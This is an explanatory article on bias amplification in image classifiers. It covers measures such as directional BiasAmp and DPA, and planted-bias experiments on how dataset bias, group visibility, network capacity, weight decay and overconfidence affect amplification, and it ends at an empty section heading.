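# Which training conditions make a classifier amplify bias: dataset bias, model capacity, training time, training-set size and regularisation

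## What bias amplification is and how it is measured

Bias amplification occurs when a classifier's predictions differ between groups by more than the labels in its data do. A classifier is a model that predicts which class an input belongs to, such as which activity a photograph shows. The groups may be men and women, or artificial groups that researchers add to the data to stand in for them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) gave bias amplification its name in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model on imSitu, a collection of images labelled with an activity and who is performing it, and kept 212 activities that people perform, in roughly 60,000 images. Women were the cooks in about two thirds of the training images of cooking, but they made up 84% of the cooks in the model's labels for unseen images. The male share fell from 40% to 12% for serving and rose from 88% to 100% for tuning.

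Averaged over all activities, the bias towards the more common gender grew by 0.050 on one set of unseen images and by 0.042 on another. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and the effect was larger (0.072) among activities where one gender already held more than 70% of the roles. A second model, which recognised 66 kinds of object in the COCO image collection, gave a similar average of 0.040. Both systems used a convolutional network from the mid-2010s to extract image features and a statistical model to score gender jointly with activities or objects. These are early results and do not show how current systems behave.

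A model that put women in two thirds of its cooking predictions would have reproduced the bias in its data. The rise to 84% is the amplification, and the data alone cannot explain it, because the unseen images came from the same source as the training images. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed how much can depend on the model. In the COCO predictions, the model had labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, when the true share was 71.2%. Without changing the images or the network, they moved the decision threshold, the score above which the model predicts "man", until the predicted share of men matched the true share. Amplification dropped from 0.040 to 0.001. Since one setting can have this effect, it makes sense to ask how other choices, most of which concern training, affect amplification.

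### The vocabulary of training

A neural network computes its predictions using adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels in the training set. Researchers then evaluate the trained model on a test set, made up of examples not used in training.

Training time is usually counted in epochs, which are full passes through the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a training set of 1,000 examples processed 50 at a time, which gives 20 weight updates per epoch. The learning rate sets how large each update is, and many training recipes lower it in steps over time. A model has converged when further training no longer improves it.

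The depth of a network is its number of layers. In image networks, width is the number of channels in each layer, or roughly how many different features the layer can compute in parallel. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18 layers, even on its own training data. To fix this, they introduced the residual network, or ResNet, in which shortcut connections carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the output. The layers then only have to learn a correction to their input. With shortcuts, the error on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, was 27.9% for the 18-layer network and 25.0% for the 34-layer one. Experiments that vary depth rely on this design, since without it a deeper network might do worse simply because it trained badly.

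Increasing a model's depth or width raises its capacity, the complexity of the functions it can fit. A high-capacity model can overfit, matching its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training set exactly. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, note that some highly overparameterised models predict new data well, often because of regularisation. This contradicts the older statistical intuition that such models overfit.

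Regularisation is any technique for keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, also called an L2 or ridge penalty, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero and lowers the model's effective capacity. Early stopping ends training before the model has converged, typically when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling.

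### From the 2017 measure to a directional one

For each activity the model had to predict, Zhao and colleagues computed the share of images showing a man and the share showing a woman. If a gender's share in the training labels exceeded one half, they counted the activity as biased towards that gender and recorded how much the share rose in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in this procedure.

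The metric measures only positive correlations. Suppose that 40 of 50 people in one group are painting, and 10 of 50 in another. A model that misses all ten painters in the second group scores 0.2. A model that wrongly marks all ten non-painters in the first group as painting scores only 0.033, though both models make ten errors that strengthen the link between group and painting.

The 2017 measure can also treat an object as biased towards a group simply because that group is common in the dataset. COCO shows about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appear in 56% of the images with ovens, and the measure treats ovens as biased towards men. But men appear less often with ovens than in the dataset as a whole, so ovens are correlated with women. The model exaggerated that correlation, and the measure recorded this as a 0.10 reduction in bias.

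The measure's last fault is that it doesn't separate the effect of gender on the objects a model predicts from the effect of objects on the gender it predicts. Men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the labels to 83% in the predictions because keyboards led the model to predict men. The rise alone could suggest that men led it to predict keyboards, but it predicted keyboards too rarely in images of men.

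Their replacement measures each direction separately. Write A for the set of groups and T for the set of classes. For each group a and class t, take the difference

Δ = P(the model predicts t, given group a) − P(the label is t, given group a)

and set y = 1 if a and t occur together in the labels more often than they would if group and class were independent, and y = 0 otherwise. Then

BiasAmp(A→T) = 1/(|A|·|T|) × the sum, over every a and t, of [ y·Δ − (1 − y)·Δ ]

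The term y sets the sign, so that a rise counts as amplification where group and class already tend to occur together, and a fall counts as amplification where they already tend not to. A positive total means amplification and a negative total means dampening. Both of the faulty painting models above score 0.1, as they should.

A companion measure, BiasAmp(T→A), conditions on the class and tracks predictions of the group. The two measures moved in opposite directions when Wang and Russakovsky trained networks on COCO images with the people progressively masked. Masking reduces gender's influence on object predictions, and A→T fell as expected, from 0.0009 to −0.0051. T→A rose from 0.027 to 0.049 as the networks predicted gender from the surroundings. The 2017 measure also rose, from 0.010 to 0.019, and a reader who had only that number would have concluded that hiding gender made object recognition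 more biased.

Only A→T, the direction from group to class, matters for the training conditions studied here, because the question is whether a person's group, or a planted stand-in for it, shifts the prediction of something else. T→A applies only to models that predict the group itself, and Wang and Russakovsky argue that there are few situations in which a model should predict a sensitive attribute. The arrow marks which quantity is held fixed and does not imply causation.

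### A worked example

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, split images into two groups by inverting some of them, which makes them look like photographic negatives. They inverted images from the positive class with probability 1/2 − ε and images from the negative class with probability 1/2 + ε. The dataset bias is ε. When ε is 0, the group carries no information about the class, and when ε is 1/2, the group determines the class.

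Suppose ε = 0.3 and there are equal numbers of positive and negative images. Then 80% of the non-inverted images and 20% of the inverted ones are positive. Suppose also that a trained model predicts "positive" for 85% of the non-inverted images and 15% of the inverted ones.

| Group | Class | Share in labels | Share in predictions | Δ | y | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inverted | Positive | 80% | 85% | +0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
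| Non-inverted | Negative | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inverted | Positive | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Inverted | Negative | 80% | 85% | +0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

All four signed differences are 0.05, so their average, the amplification, is 0.05.

A model that classified images by group alone would call every non-inverted image positive and every inverted image negative. Its predicted shares would be 100% and 0%, so both differences and the score would be 0.20, the highest score possible on these data. It would still be right four times in five, which is why a model can easily come to rely on the group. In general, the maximum score is 1/2 − ε, so a score of 0.05 is a larger fraction of the maximum in a strongly biased dataset than in a mildly biased one.

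Some studies skip the averaging. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, subtracts the gap between groups in the labels from the gap in the predictions. In the example above, the gap grows from 60 to 70 percentage points, which gives 0.10, twice the averaged figure for the same model.

### What the number leaves out

A score of zero means that the predictions are as biased as the labels. In the example, a model with zero amplification would still classify 80% of one group as positive and 20% of the other. That may be acceptable where the labels are true, as with objects in a photograph, but it is much harder to defend where they record past decisions about people. Wang and Russakovsky compared two racial groups in COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Amplification was close to zero at almost every risk threshold.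 But at every realistic threshold, the groups differed widely in their false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had marked as high risk.

The score is also a poor measure of accuracy. A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, but so does a model that mistakes ten positives for negatives and ten negatives for positives within the same group, because these errors leave the group's rates unchanged. Positive and negative differences can also cancel across classes. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) gives an example using the 2017 measure in which one attribute had a difference of 0.61 and another −0.60, for a total of about zero. The paper proposes averaging absolute values, which prevents the cancelling but no longer separates amplification from dampening.

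Retraining the same network from a different random start barely changes its accuracy but can change its bias amplification considerably. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each on photographs of faces, the confidence intervals for amplification overlapped too much to rank the designs, although they could distinguish datasets with different degrees of imbalance on the same task. A difference between two single training runs is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any training condition.

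The directional measure cannot detect bias when the labels are balanced, which is its most important limit for experiments with balanced groups. If every group has the same share of each class, no pair gets y = 1, every difference takes a minus sign, and the differences for the two classes cancel, whatever the model predicts. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which half of the people cooking are women, but the women usually wear hairnets, which nobody has labelled. A model could link hairnets, women and cooking, and the directional measure would still be zero.

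Their alternative, DPA, measures how well the group predicts the class. They train one small auxiliary model to guess the true labels from the group and another to guess the classifier's predictions from the group, then score how well each does. If D is the score for the labels and M the score for the predictions, DPA = (M − D)/(M + D), which lies between −1 and 1. Before comparing, they flip some of the true labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the classifier, so that ordinary errors are not counted as bias. On a gender-balanced part of imSitu, nine networks all scored zero on the directional measure, but DPA ranked them in the same order as a separate test of how strongly the concept of gender influenced their predictions.

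DPA does not settle the matter, because it defines unbiased data differently. If 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs and a quarter of each group is hired, the data are unbiased by the directional measure, but by DPA the unequal counts make them biased. Tokas and colleagues themselves recommend the directional measure for such cases. Leakage, an older predictability measure, compares how well a second model can recover the group from the labels and from the predictions. It is still used, for example in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), but it cannot separate the two directions.

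The directional measure suits the planted-bias experiments well because the researchers set the strength of the correlation themselves. Much of the other evidence on training conditions uses different measures. Studies of balanced groups compare accuracy gaps using a ratio called the difficulty amplification factor. Studies of minority groups report worst-group error, the highest test error among the combinations of class and group. Some theoretical studies ignore groups and measure how much a model overpredicts a class relative to how often that class occurs. A change in training can lower one of these quantities and raise another, so two studies that disagree about larger networks, for example, may both be right about what they measured.

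## Planted-bias experiments: the amount of bias in the data and how easily the group is seen

The most direct way to find out how dataset bias affects amplification is to plant a bias of known strength and train the same network on many versions of the data. Hall and colleagues did this with three public image collections. Fashion MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in 10 categories. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, in 10 and 100 categories respectively.

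### How the experiments worked

Hall and colleagues randomly assigned the categories in each collection to a positive or a negative class. For example, trousers, sandals and bags might be positive, and coats and boots negative. They then created the two groups as in the earlier worked example, by inverting positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at 1/2 + ε. At ε = 0.1, this inverts 40% of the positives and 60% of the negatives. At ε = 0.4, it inverts 10% and 90%.

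Each network was a ResNet trained for 500 epochs. After a warm-up period, the learning rate dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. The training images were cropped, flipped and resized, a common way to add variety to a small dataset.

Men and women in a photo collection may differ in their surroundings, their distance from the camera or the accuracy of their labels, and any of these could cause a model's errors. Planting the bias rules out these explanations, because an inverted boot differs from a normal boot only in being inverted. The researchers also know ε exactly, and they can change it or the network while keeping everything else the same.

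The experiments are less realistic as a result. Inversion changes the whole image, so a network can detect it almost anywhere in the picture, while a person's gender usually shows in fewer and less consistent cues. The random sorting also makes the class unusually hard to learn, because trousers and bags share no obvious feature that coats and boots lack. Both choices make a network more likely to rely on the group, so the effects may differ in size on other tasks. Hall and colleagues called for tests with more than two classes and with real-world biases. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI research should study how models change during training, adds that the results cover only classifiers and that each stage of training a language model could amplify or dampen bias in its own way.

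### The effect of dataset bias

On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-100, the models did not amplify bias at ε = 0. They amplified it at intermediate values of ε, by an amount that rose at first and then fell as ε approached 1/2. On CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a smaller ε, and the models dampened the bias at ε = 1/2.

The most biased data therefore didn't produce the most amplification. Much of this pattern follows from how the measure is calculated. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the test images have the same ε as the training images. Call an image "matching" if its group usually goes with its class (a normal positive or an inverted negative) and "conflicting" otherwise. Within each group, 1/2 + ε of the images are matching and 1/2 − ε are conflicting. Let m be the model's error rate on matching images and c its error rate on conflicting ones.

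An error on a conflicting image moves it into the class that its group already favours, which strengthens the link between group and class. An error on a matching image weakens the link. The directional measure then comes to

amplification = (1/2 − ε) · c − (1/2 + ε) · m

The score is highest, at 1/2 − ε, when the model gets every conflicting image wrong (c = 1) and every matching image right (m = 0). This ceiling falls from 0.4 at ε = 0.1 to 0.1 at ε = 0.4 and to zero at ε = 1/2, where no conflicting images are left. Any amplification at intermediate values of ε must therefore shrink as ε approaches 1/2, however the network classifies the images.

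The same formula explains the negative values. At ε = 1/2 every image is matching, so every error counts as dampening and the score is minus the error rate. A negative score on CIFAR-100 at this setting means the models still made some mistakes, even though an image's group determined its class.

The directional measure is always zero on balanced labels, so the zero at ε = 0 does not show that the models ignored the group. Tokas and colleagues planted a hidden bias in a gender-balanced part of COCO using one-pixel shortcuts, tiny changes to an image that a network can use instead of the image's content. Their own metric, DPA, was the only one of those they compared that detected the resulting amplification.

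The formula also caps the amplification score at the model's error rate, because its first term is the share of all images that are conflicting and misclassified. A model with a 5% error rate, for example, cannot score above 0.05. Harder tasks therefore allow higher scores, which is one reason not to compare raw scores between Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-100.

Comparing scores between levels of ε is even harder. In the table, a model trained on mildly biased data has the same score as one trained on strongly biased data.

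| ε | Score | Ceiling | Score as a share of the ceiling | Gap between groups, labels → predictions | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 12.5% | 20 → 30 points | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% | 80 → 90 points | 12.5% |

The second model amplifies four times as much as the first relative to the ceiling, but only a quarter as much relative to the bias already in the data. Tokas and colleagues prefer the latter kind of comparison because they find a model that introduces bias into unbiased data more worrying than one that adds the same amount to heavily biased data. Dividing by the ceiling is better for measuring how far a model has gone towards classifying by group alone. The raw score makes neither adjustment, so although it peaks at intermediate bias, the other two measures may not.

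This does not make the observed amplification an artefact. The ceiling limits how high a score can go, but a model could still score zero at every ε by classifying every image correctly or by making equal numbers of matching and conflicting errors. The networks scored above zero because they made more conflicting errors than matching ones.

### Why a model would follow the group

A small calculation shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a model of Hall and colleagues' networks.

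In this example, ε = 0.3 and a classifier gets two cues from each image. The group cue shows whether the image is inverted, and it predicts the class correctly 80% of the time. The class cue comes from the object itself. It is correct 70% of the time in one version of the problem and 90% in the other, and its errors don't depend on the group. The classifier labels each image "positive" or "negative" to maximise accuracy.

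When the cues agree, the classifier gives the answer they share. When they disagree, it does best to follow the more reliable one, so its answer always matches that cue.

| Class cue is right | Cue the classifier follows | Accuracy | Predicted positive, normal images | Predicted positive, inverted images | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Group | 80% | 100% | 0% | +0.20 |
| 90% | Class | 90% | 74% | 26% | −0.06 |

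The true shares of positives are 80% and 20%. With the weaker class cue, the classifier gets every conflicting image wrong, and bias amplification reaches its ceiling of 0.20. With the stronger cue, it gets 10% of the matching images and 10% of the conflicting images wrong. Matching images are more common, so more of these errors weaken the bias than strengthen it, and the classifier slightly dampens the bias (0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.06).

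In both cases the classifier is as accurate as the cues allow. Maximising accuracy with a weak class cue can therefore amplify bias, even without any fault in training.

The switch happens where the two cues are equally reliable, at ε = 0.2 for the 70% cue and ε = 0.4 for the 90% cue. Below that point the classifier follows the class cue and dampens the bias. Above it, the score jumps to the ceiling and then falls gradually to zero. Real images vary in difficulty, so a network would follow the group on the hardest images first, and the score would rise more gradually. A harder class should therefore give an earlier peak. This fits the earlier peak on CIFAR-100, whose two classes each combine many more kinds of object, although the calculation doesn't establish the cause.

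The jump also depends on the classifier having to give a definite answer. With the 70% cue, a normal image has about a 90% chance of being positive if the cues agree and a 63% chance if they disagree. These probabilities average exactly 80% over all normal images, which is the true share of positives. Amplification appears only when the classifier labels the images positive in both cases.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found a similar sensitivity to the final step in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in a series of steps. One model was trained on handwritten digits, 90% of which had the background colour assigned to that digit. Less than 90% of the digits it generated had the assigned colour when it used few steps, and more than 90% did when it used many. Raising the guidance scale, a setting that makes the output follow the requested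 class more closely, also changed the result from reduction to amplification. Their measure is the share of generated images that fit the planted bias, so the numbers aren't comparable with those for classifiers. But the trained model stayed the same throughout, so measured amplification can't always be attributed to training alone.

### Changing how easily the group can be seen

Hall and colleagues directly tested the effect of the group's visibility. They blended two CIFAR-10 pictures into one, rather than inverting images. The first picture determined the class and the second determined the group. For example, an image might show an aeroplane, which the model had to recognise, with a faint bird laid over it. They paired the pictures so that one group went mostly with positive images and the other mostly with negative ones. A weight, η, set how strongly the group picture showed, from faint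 at low values to dominant at high ones.

At low η the models dampened the bias. They amplified it only when the group was clearly easier to see than the class, so a correlation between group and class was not enough to cause amplification in these experiments.

The results at the two ends of the range are unsurprising. If the group is invisible, a model's errors fall equally on matching and conflicting images, which gives dampening, as in the second row of the table above. If the class is invisible, a model can use only the group, and the most accurate model scores at the ceiling. The middle of the range is more informative because both pictures are visible and a model could in principle use either. However, raising η makes the group clearer and the class fainter at the same time, so the experiment supports a claim about their relative difficulty but can't separate the effect of a visible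 group from that of an obscured class.

Wang and Russakovsky's masking experiment on COCO comes closer to changing only how visible the group is, because hiding the people left most of the surrounding objects in view. Gender-to-object amplification fell slightly, which agrees with the blending experiment.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that planted a different kind of bias in a disease-classification task using medical images. Researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, to imitate underdiagnosis. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then compared their accuracy on correctly labelled test images. They did this for several combinations of dataset and patient attribute, which differed in how well a model could tell the groups apart.

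They expressed this separability as an AUC, the probability that a model trained to recognise the group ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the AUC rose, the underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy while the other group stayed mostly unharmed. According to the *Primer*, this is because a model that can distinguish the groups can learn a separate, worse rule for the mislabelled group. Otherwise it has to apply one rule to everybody, and the correct labels from the other group keep that rule roughly right.

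This is a loss of accuracy, not amplification in the directional sense, because a model that reproduced the false labels would have zero amplification. It still shows that whether a planted bias affects predictions for one group depends on how visible that group is. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a related result for models that outline objects in an image. Biased outlines in the training data harmed mainly the affected group when the images revealed group membership. Otherwise, the harm could appear as a general loss of quality, which comparisons between groups may miss.

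### When the easier cue wins despite being less reliable

Unlike the classifier in the two-cue calculation, networks often don't weigh their cues perfectly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a feature "easy to recognise". A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the class, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

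They generated artificial data from two features. The "core" feature indicated the right class 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature was never more reliable and usually less so. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up in the input, which added no information about the class. They then trained small networks on 3,200 examples and compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the network relies on the shortcut as much as the optimal classifier does.

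When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function (the step that lets a network compute more than weighted sums) was enough to produce it.

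A similar effect appeared in an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet-18) trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable guide. Hermann and colleagues also tested Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a guide to the class label and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the other type's usual background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour raised that accuracy.

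In the two-cue calculation, a classifier with a 90% class cue would never follow an 80% group cue. Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that a real network might if the group were easy enough to extract, in which case the calculation would understate how readily amplification starts. But they measured shortcut bias rather than the directional measure, and they didn't report how often each group received each class, so the size of any understatement is unknown.

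Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, extended the idea to data where nobody has set the availability by hand. They scored the availability of labels by how closely the labels match the patterns that a network learns fastest. In a version of the MNIST digits with a small patch in the corner of some images, enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels made the patch label more available. In Waterbirds and in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the labels that a ResNet-18 had learned by mistake were more available than the true ones. Lim and colleagues identified those mistaken labels from the network's own predictions, so the Waterbirds and CelebA result is more of a consistency check than an independent prediction.

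Their mathematics also bears on the amount of bias. They analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples, where the largest clusters are those that fit the shortcut. In a simple case, with the cluster centres at right angles to one another, the trained network gives cluster k a weight of

w = π·d / (s + π·d²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from the origin, and s is the average variance within clusters. When the examples within clusters vary, a larger share gives a larger weight, so the model relies more on the shortcut when the data is more biased. But if the examples within each cluster are nearly identical, s is close to zero, π cancels out, and the weight is 1/d however common the cluster is. Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small nonlinear network, whose decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the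 variance was large.

A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the amount of bias and the visibility of the group into one condition. It concerns spurious correlations, in which the class goes along with a feature that doesn't define it, as group does here. In the terms used for the planted-bias experiments, a network initially learns the group signal faster than the class signal if

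2ε × (strength of the group signal) > (strength of the class signal)

For the classifier to learn the group signal first, that signal has to be more than five times as strong as the class signal at ε = 0.1, but only more than 1.25 times as strong at ε = 0.4. A weak correlation can therefore matter when the group is very easy to see, and a strong one may not matter when the group is faint. This condition applies to the start of training and doesn't give the amount of amplification at the end.

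## Planted-bias experiments: network depth, width and weight decay

How easily a network picks up a cue depends partly on its capacity, since a network too small to recognise the class may still detect the group. Hall and colleagues tested this by training networks of different capacities on their inverted CIFAR-100 images. They started with a 110-layer ResNet and varied one setting at a time, at several levels of dataset bias: the depth from 8 to 110 layers, the width of the first layer from 4 to 64 channels, and the weight decay from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻².

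### The V-shaped result

Amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity. Adding layers or channels to the smallest networks first reduced amplification and then increased it. Strengthening weight decay also reduced it and then increased it, but stronger decay is supposed to lower capacity, so the strongest decay corresponds to the smallest networks.

Hall and colleagues suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A small or heavily regularised network has difficulty learning the class, which in these experiments is an arbitrary mixture of object categories. It can still detect inversion, so it relies on the group. A large network can detect both class and group, and it uses the group as extra evidence to raise its confidence. When an image's class is unclear, that evidence could change the prediction.

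The two causes are conjectures, because the amplification scores measure how a network's errors are distributed across the groups, not which features the network used. A more direct test would be to invert a test image, change nothing else and check whether the prediction changes.

### More accurate networks can amplify more

Accuracy rose steadily with depth and width, while bias amplification first fell and then rose. Beyond the point of lowest amplification, larger networks therefore made fewer mistakes but amplified bias more.

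The formula for the planted-bias experiments shows how both can happen. Let E be the error rate and A the amplification. Misclassified conflicting images then make up (E + A)/2 of the test set, and misclassified matching images make up (E − A)/2. On the low-capacity side of the V, E and A fall together as networks grow, so errors on conflicting images must become rarer. On the high-capacity side, E falls while A rises, so errors on matching images must become rarer, but errors on conflicting images could become rarer or more common.

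The table gives an example with invented numbers, for ε = 0.3.

| Network | Error rate, matching images | Error rate, conflicting images | Overall accuracy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15% | 90% | 70% | 0.06 |
| Medium | 10% | 50% | 82% | 0.02 |
| Large | 5% | 40% | 88% | 0.04 |

The large network is more accurate than the medium one on both matching and conflicting images, yet it amplifies bias twice as much. Errors on conflicting images strengthen the link between group and class in the predictions, while errors on matching images weaken it. The large network makes half as many errors on matching images but only a fifth fewer on conflicting ones, so less of the strengthening is offset. It would still count as an improvement if measured by worst-group error or by the accuracy gap between the two kinds of image, which shrinks from 40 to 35 percentage points.

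The formula can't show whether Hall and colleagues' large networks behaved like this or made more errors on conflicting images. Either would produce the right-hand side of the V, but only the extra errors would mean that predictions had become worse for some combination of class and group.

### Other evidence on the two causes

Some researchers restrict capacity on purpose to make a network rely on a spurious correlation. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) did this in *FACTS* to find the images that break such a correlation, reasoning that a network that relied heavily on the easy feature would misclassify them. They trained ResNets with strong weight decay on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in settings such as grass or water, arranged so that the setting matched the class about 95% of the time. Accuracy was 23 percentage points higher on matching training images than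 on conflicting ones, compared with a difference of 0.1 points under standard training.

This fits the first proposed cause, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of capacity. Yenamandra and colleagues measured the gap on training images, where an ordinary network can close it by memorising the exceptions. They also gave the heavily regularised networks a very low learning rate and tried weight decay values from 10⁻³ to 2, most of them far stronger than any Hall and colleagues used.

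In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) reduced capacity by pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero. They used ResNet-18s that predict attributes of celebrity faces, such as "big nose" or "wavy hair". Their measure adapts the 2017 one by using the test labels as the baseline instead of the training labels.

When Iofinova and colleagues trained networks on 40 attributes at once, amplification rose slightly between 90% and 95% pruning and more clearly after that. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the full network and 91.1% with 99.5% of the weights removed, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the increase. When they trained a separate network for a single attribute, pruning had very little effect. Even unpruned, those networks amplified bias about as much as the most heavily pruned joint networks. They suggest that learning many attributes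 together may encourage richer features, which discourage bias until pruning removes them. In a test closer to Hall and colleagues' experiments, they also planted a group signal by turning images grey or adding a small yellow square. Amplification then increased only slightly with pruning.

Hermann and colleagues found no sign of the low-capacity side of the V. In their artificial data, with a shortcut that was much more available but slightly less reliable than the core feature, shortcut bias increased with the depth of fully connected networks. The results may differ because both of their features were simple enough for a linear model to read. A shallow network could therefore use the core feature, whereas a small ResNet sorting CIFAR-100 objects into two arbitrary classes may have been able to learn little except the shortcut. If so, the low-capacity side should appear only when the class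 is too hard for the smallest networks to learn. Their result can't confirm this, though, because shortcut bias is not the directional measure.

### Choosing the weight decay

Hall and colleagues' networks were most accurate at a weight decay of 1.9·10⁻⁴ and amplified bias least at 5.2·10⁻⁴, a penalty 2.7 times as strong. People usually tune weight decay by keeping the value with the highest validation accuracy. Here they would keep the weaker penalty, which is on the high-capacity side of the V and produces more amplification. Tuning depth or width for accuracy leads to the same side, because the largest networks were the most accurate.

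If each curve has a single turning point, only weight decay values between 1.9·10⁻⁴ and 5.2·10⁻⁴ are worth considering. Weakening the penalty below this range or strengthening it above lowers accuracy and increases amplification. Within the range, reducing amplification also reduces accuracy. A developer could decide in advance how much accuracy to give up, perhaps one percentage point, and then choose the setting with the least amplification within that limit.

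This requires a group label for every validation image, because the directional measure, unlike validation accuracy, depends on the group as well as the true and predicted classes. Hall and colleagues already had those labels because they had inverted the images themselves. For photographs of people, a developer would have to collect sensitive information such as gender or race, though only for the validation set. The developer would also need several training runs at each setting, since amplification can vary considerably between runs of the same network.

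Methods that look for conflicting images without group labels only partly make up for the missing labels. On the strongly correlated version of NICO++, Yenamandra and colleagues' method grouped suspect images into clusters. On average, about six of the ten top-ranked images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the true conflicting subset. This helps find examples to inspect, but it doesn't provide the rates that the directional measure needs.

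*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression mathematically and also suggests that there may be a best penalty for avoiding amplification. It defines amplification through gaps in test error. Neither result shows that 5.2·10⁻⁴ is a good default for other networks or datasets.

### Overconfidence

Hall and colleagues' second conjecture is about confidence, the probability that a network assigns to the class it predicts. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If fewer are correct, the network is overconfident.

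Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the mismatch. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute it by sorting predictions into equally wide confidence ranges, called bins:

ECE = the sum, over all bins, of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose half of a network's predictions have confidence 0.8 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 90% of the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. The formula uses absolute differences, so underconfidence would also raise the score.

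Guo and colleagues found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNets on CIFAR-100 grew substantially with depth and width. It fell with stronger weight decay, and kept falling well past the value that gave the best accuracy. They explain that late in training, once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident, and that a larger network can increase its confidence further. They add that they "cannot claim causality".

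In Hall and colleagues' experiments, overconfidence rose and amplification fell as capacity grew among small networks. Among large networks, both rose with capacity. Their conjecture predicts the pattern in large networks, since a network that uses the group to become more confident should show more overconfidence and more amplification.

It still doesn't show that overconfidence causes amplification, because capacity changed in every comparison and could affect each of them separately. Among the small networks, amplification fell as overconfidence rose, so overconfidence also can't be the whole explanation.

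A more basic problem is that the directional measure counts predicted classes and ignores the network's confidence. Guo and colleagues' remedy for overconfidence, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw output scores by a single number chosen on validation data. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It changed no predicted classes, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest. Temperature scaling would therefore remove much of any overconfidence in Hall and colleagues' networks without changing the amplification score.

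Moving the decision threshold, by contrast, does change predictions. When Iofinova and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each attribute so that the network predicted it about as often as it occurred, amplification fell at every level of pruning and almost disappeared at levels up to 90%. In their joint networks, pruning 99.5% of the weights improved calibration, reducing the average ECE from 0.054 to 0.013, but increased amplification, much as on the low-capacity side of the V.

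A narrower version of the conjecture could still be true, in which large networks learn to treat the group as evidence, which makes them both more confident and more biased. An overall ECE can't test this. A better test would compare a network's confidence on matching and conflicting images of similar difficulty, and check whether the difference grows with capacity.

The link between size and overconfidence is weaker in some other models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that, on test data similar to the training data, calibration worsened only slightly with size, and that size couldn't fully explain the differences between model families. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger versions of models that answer questions about medical images. Calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened in 7.

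### How far the V-shape extends

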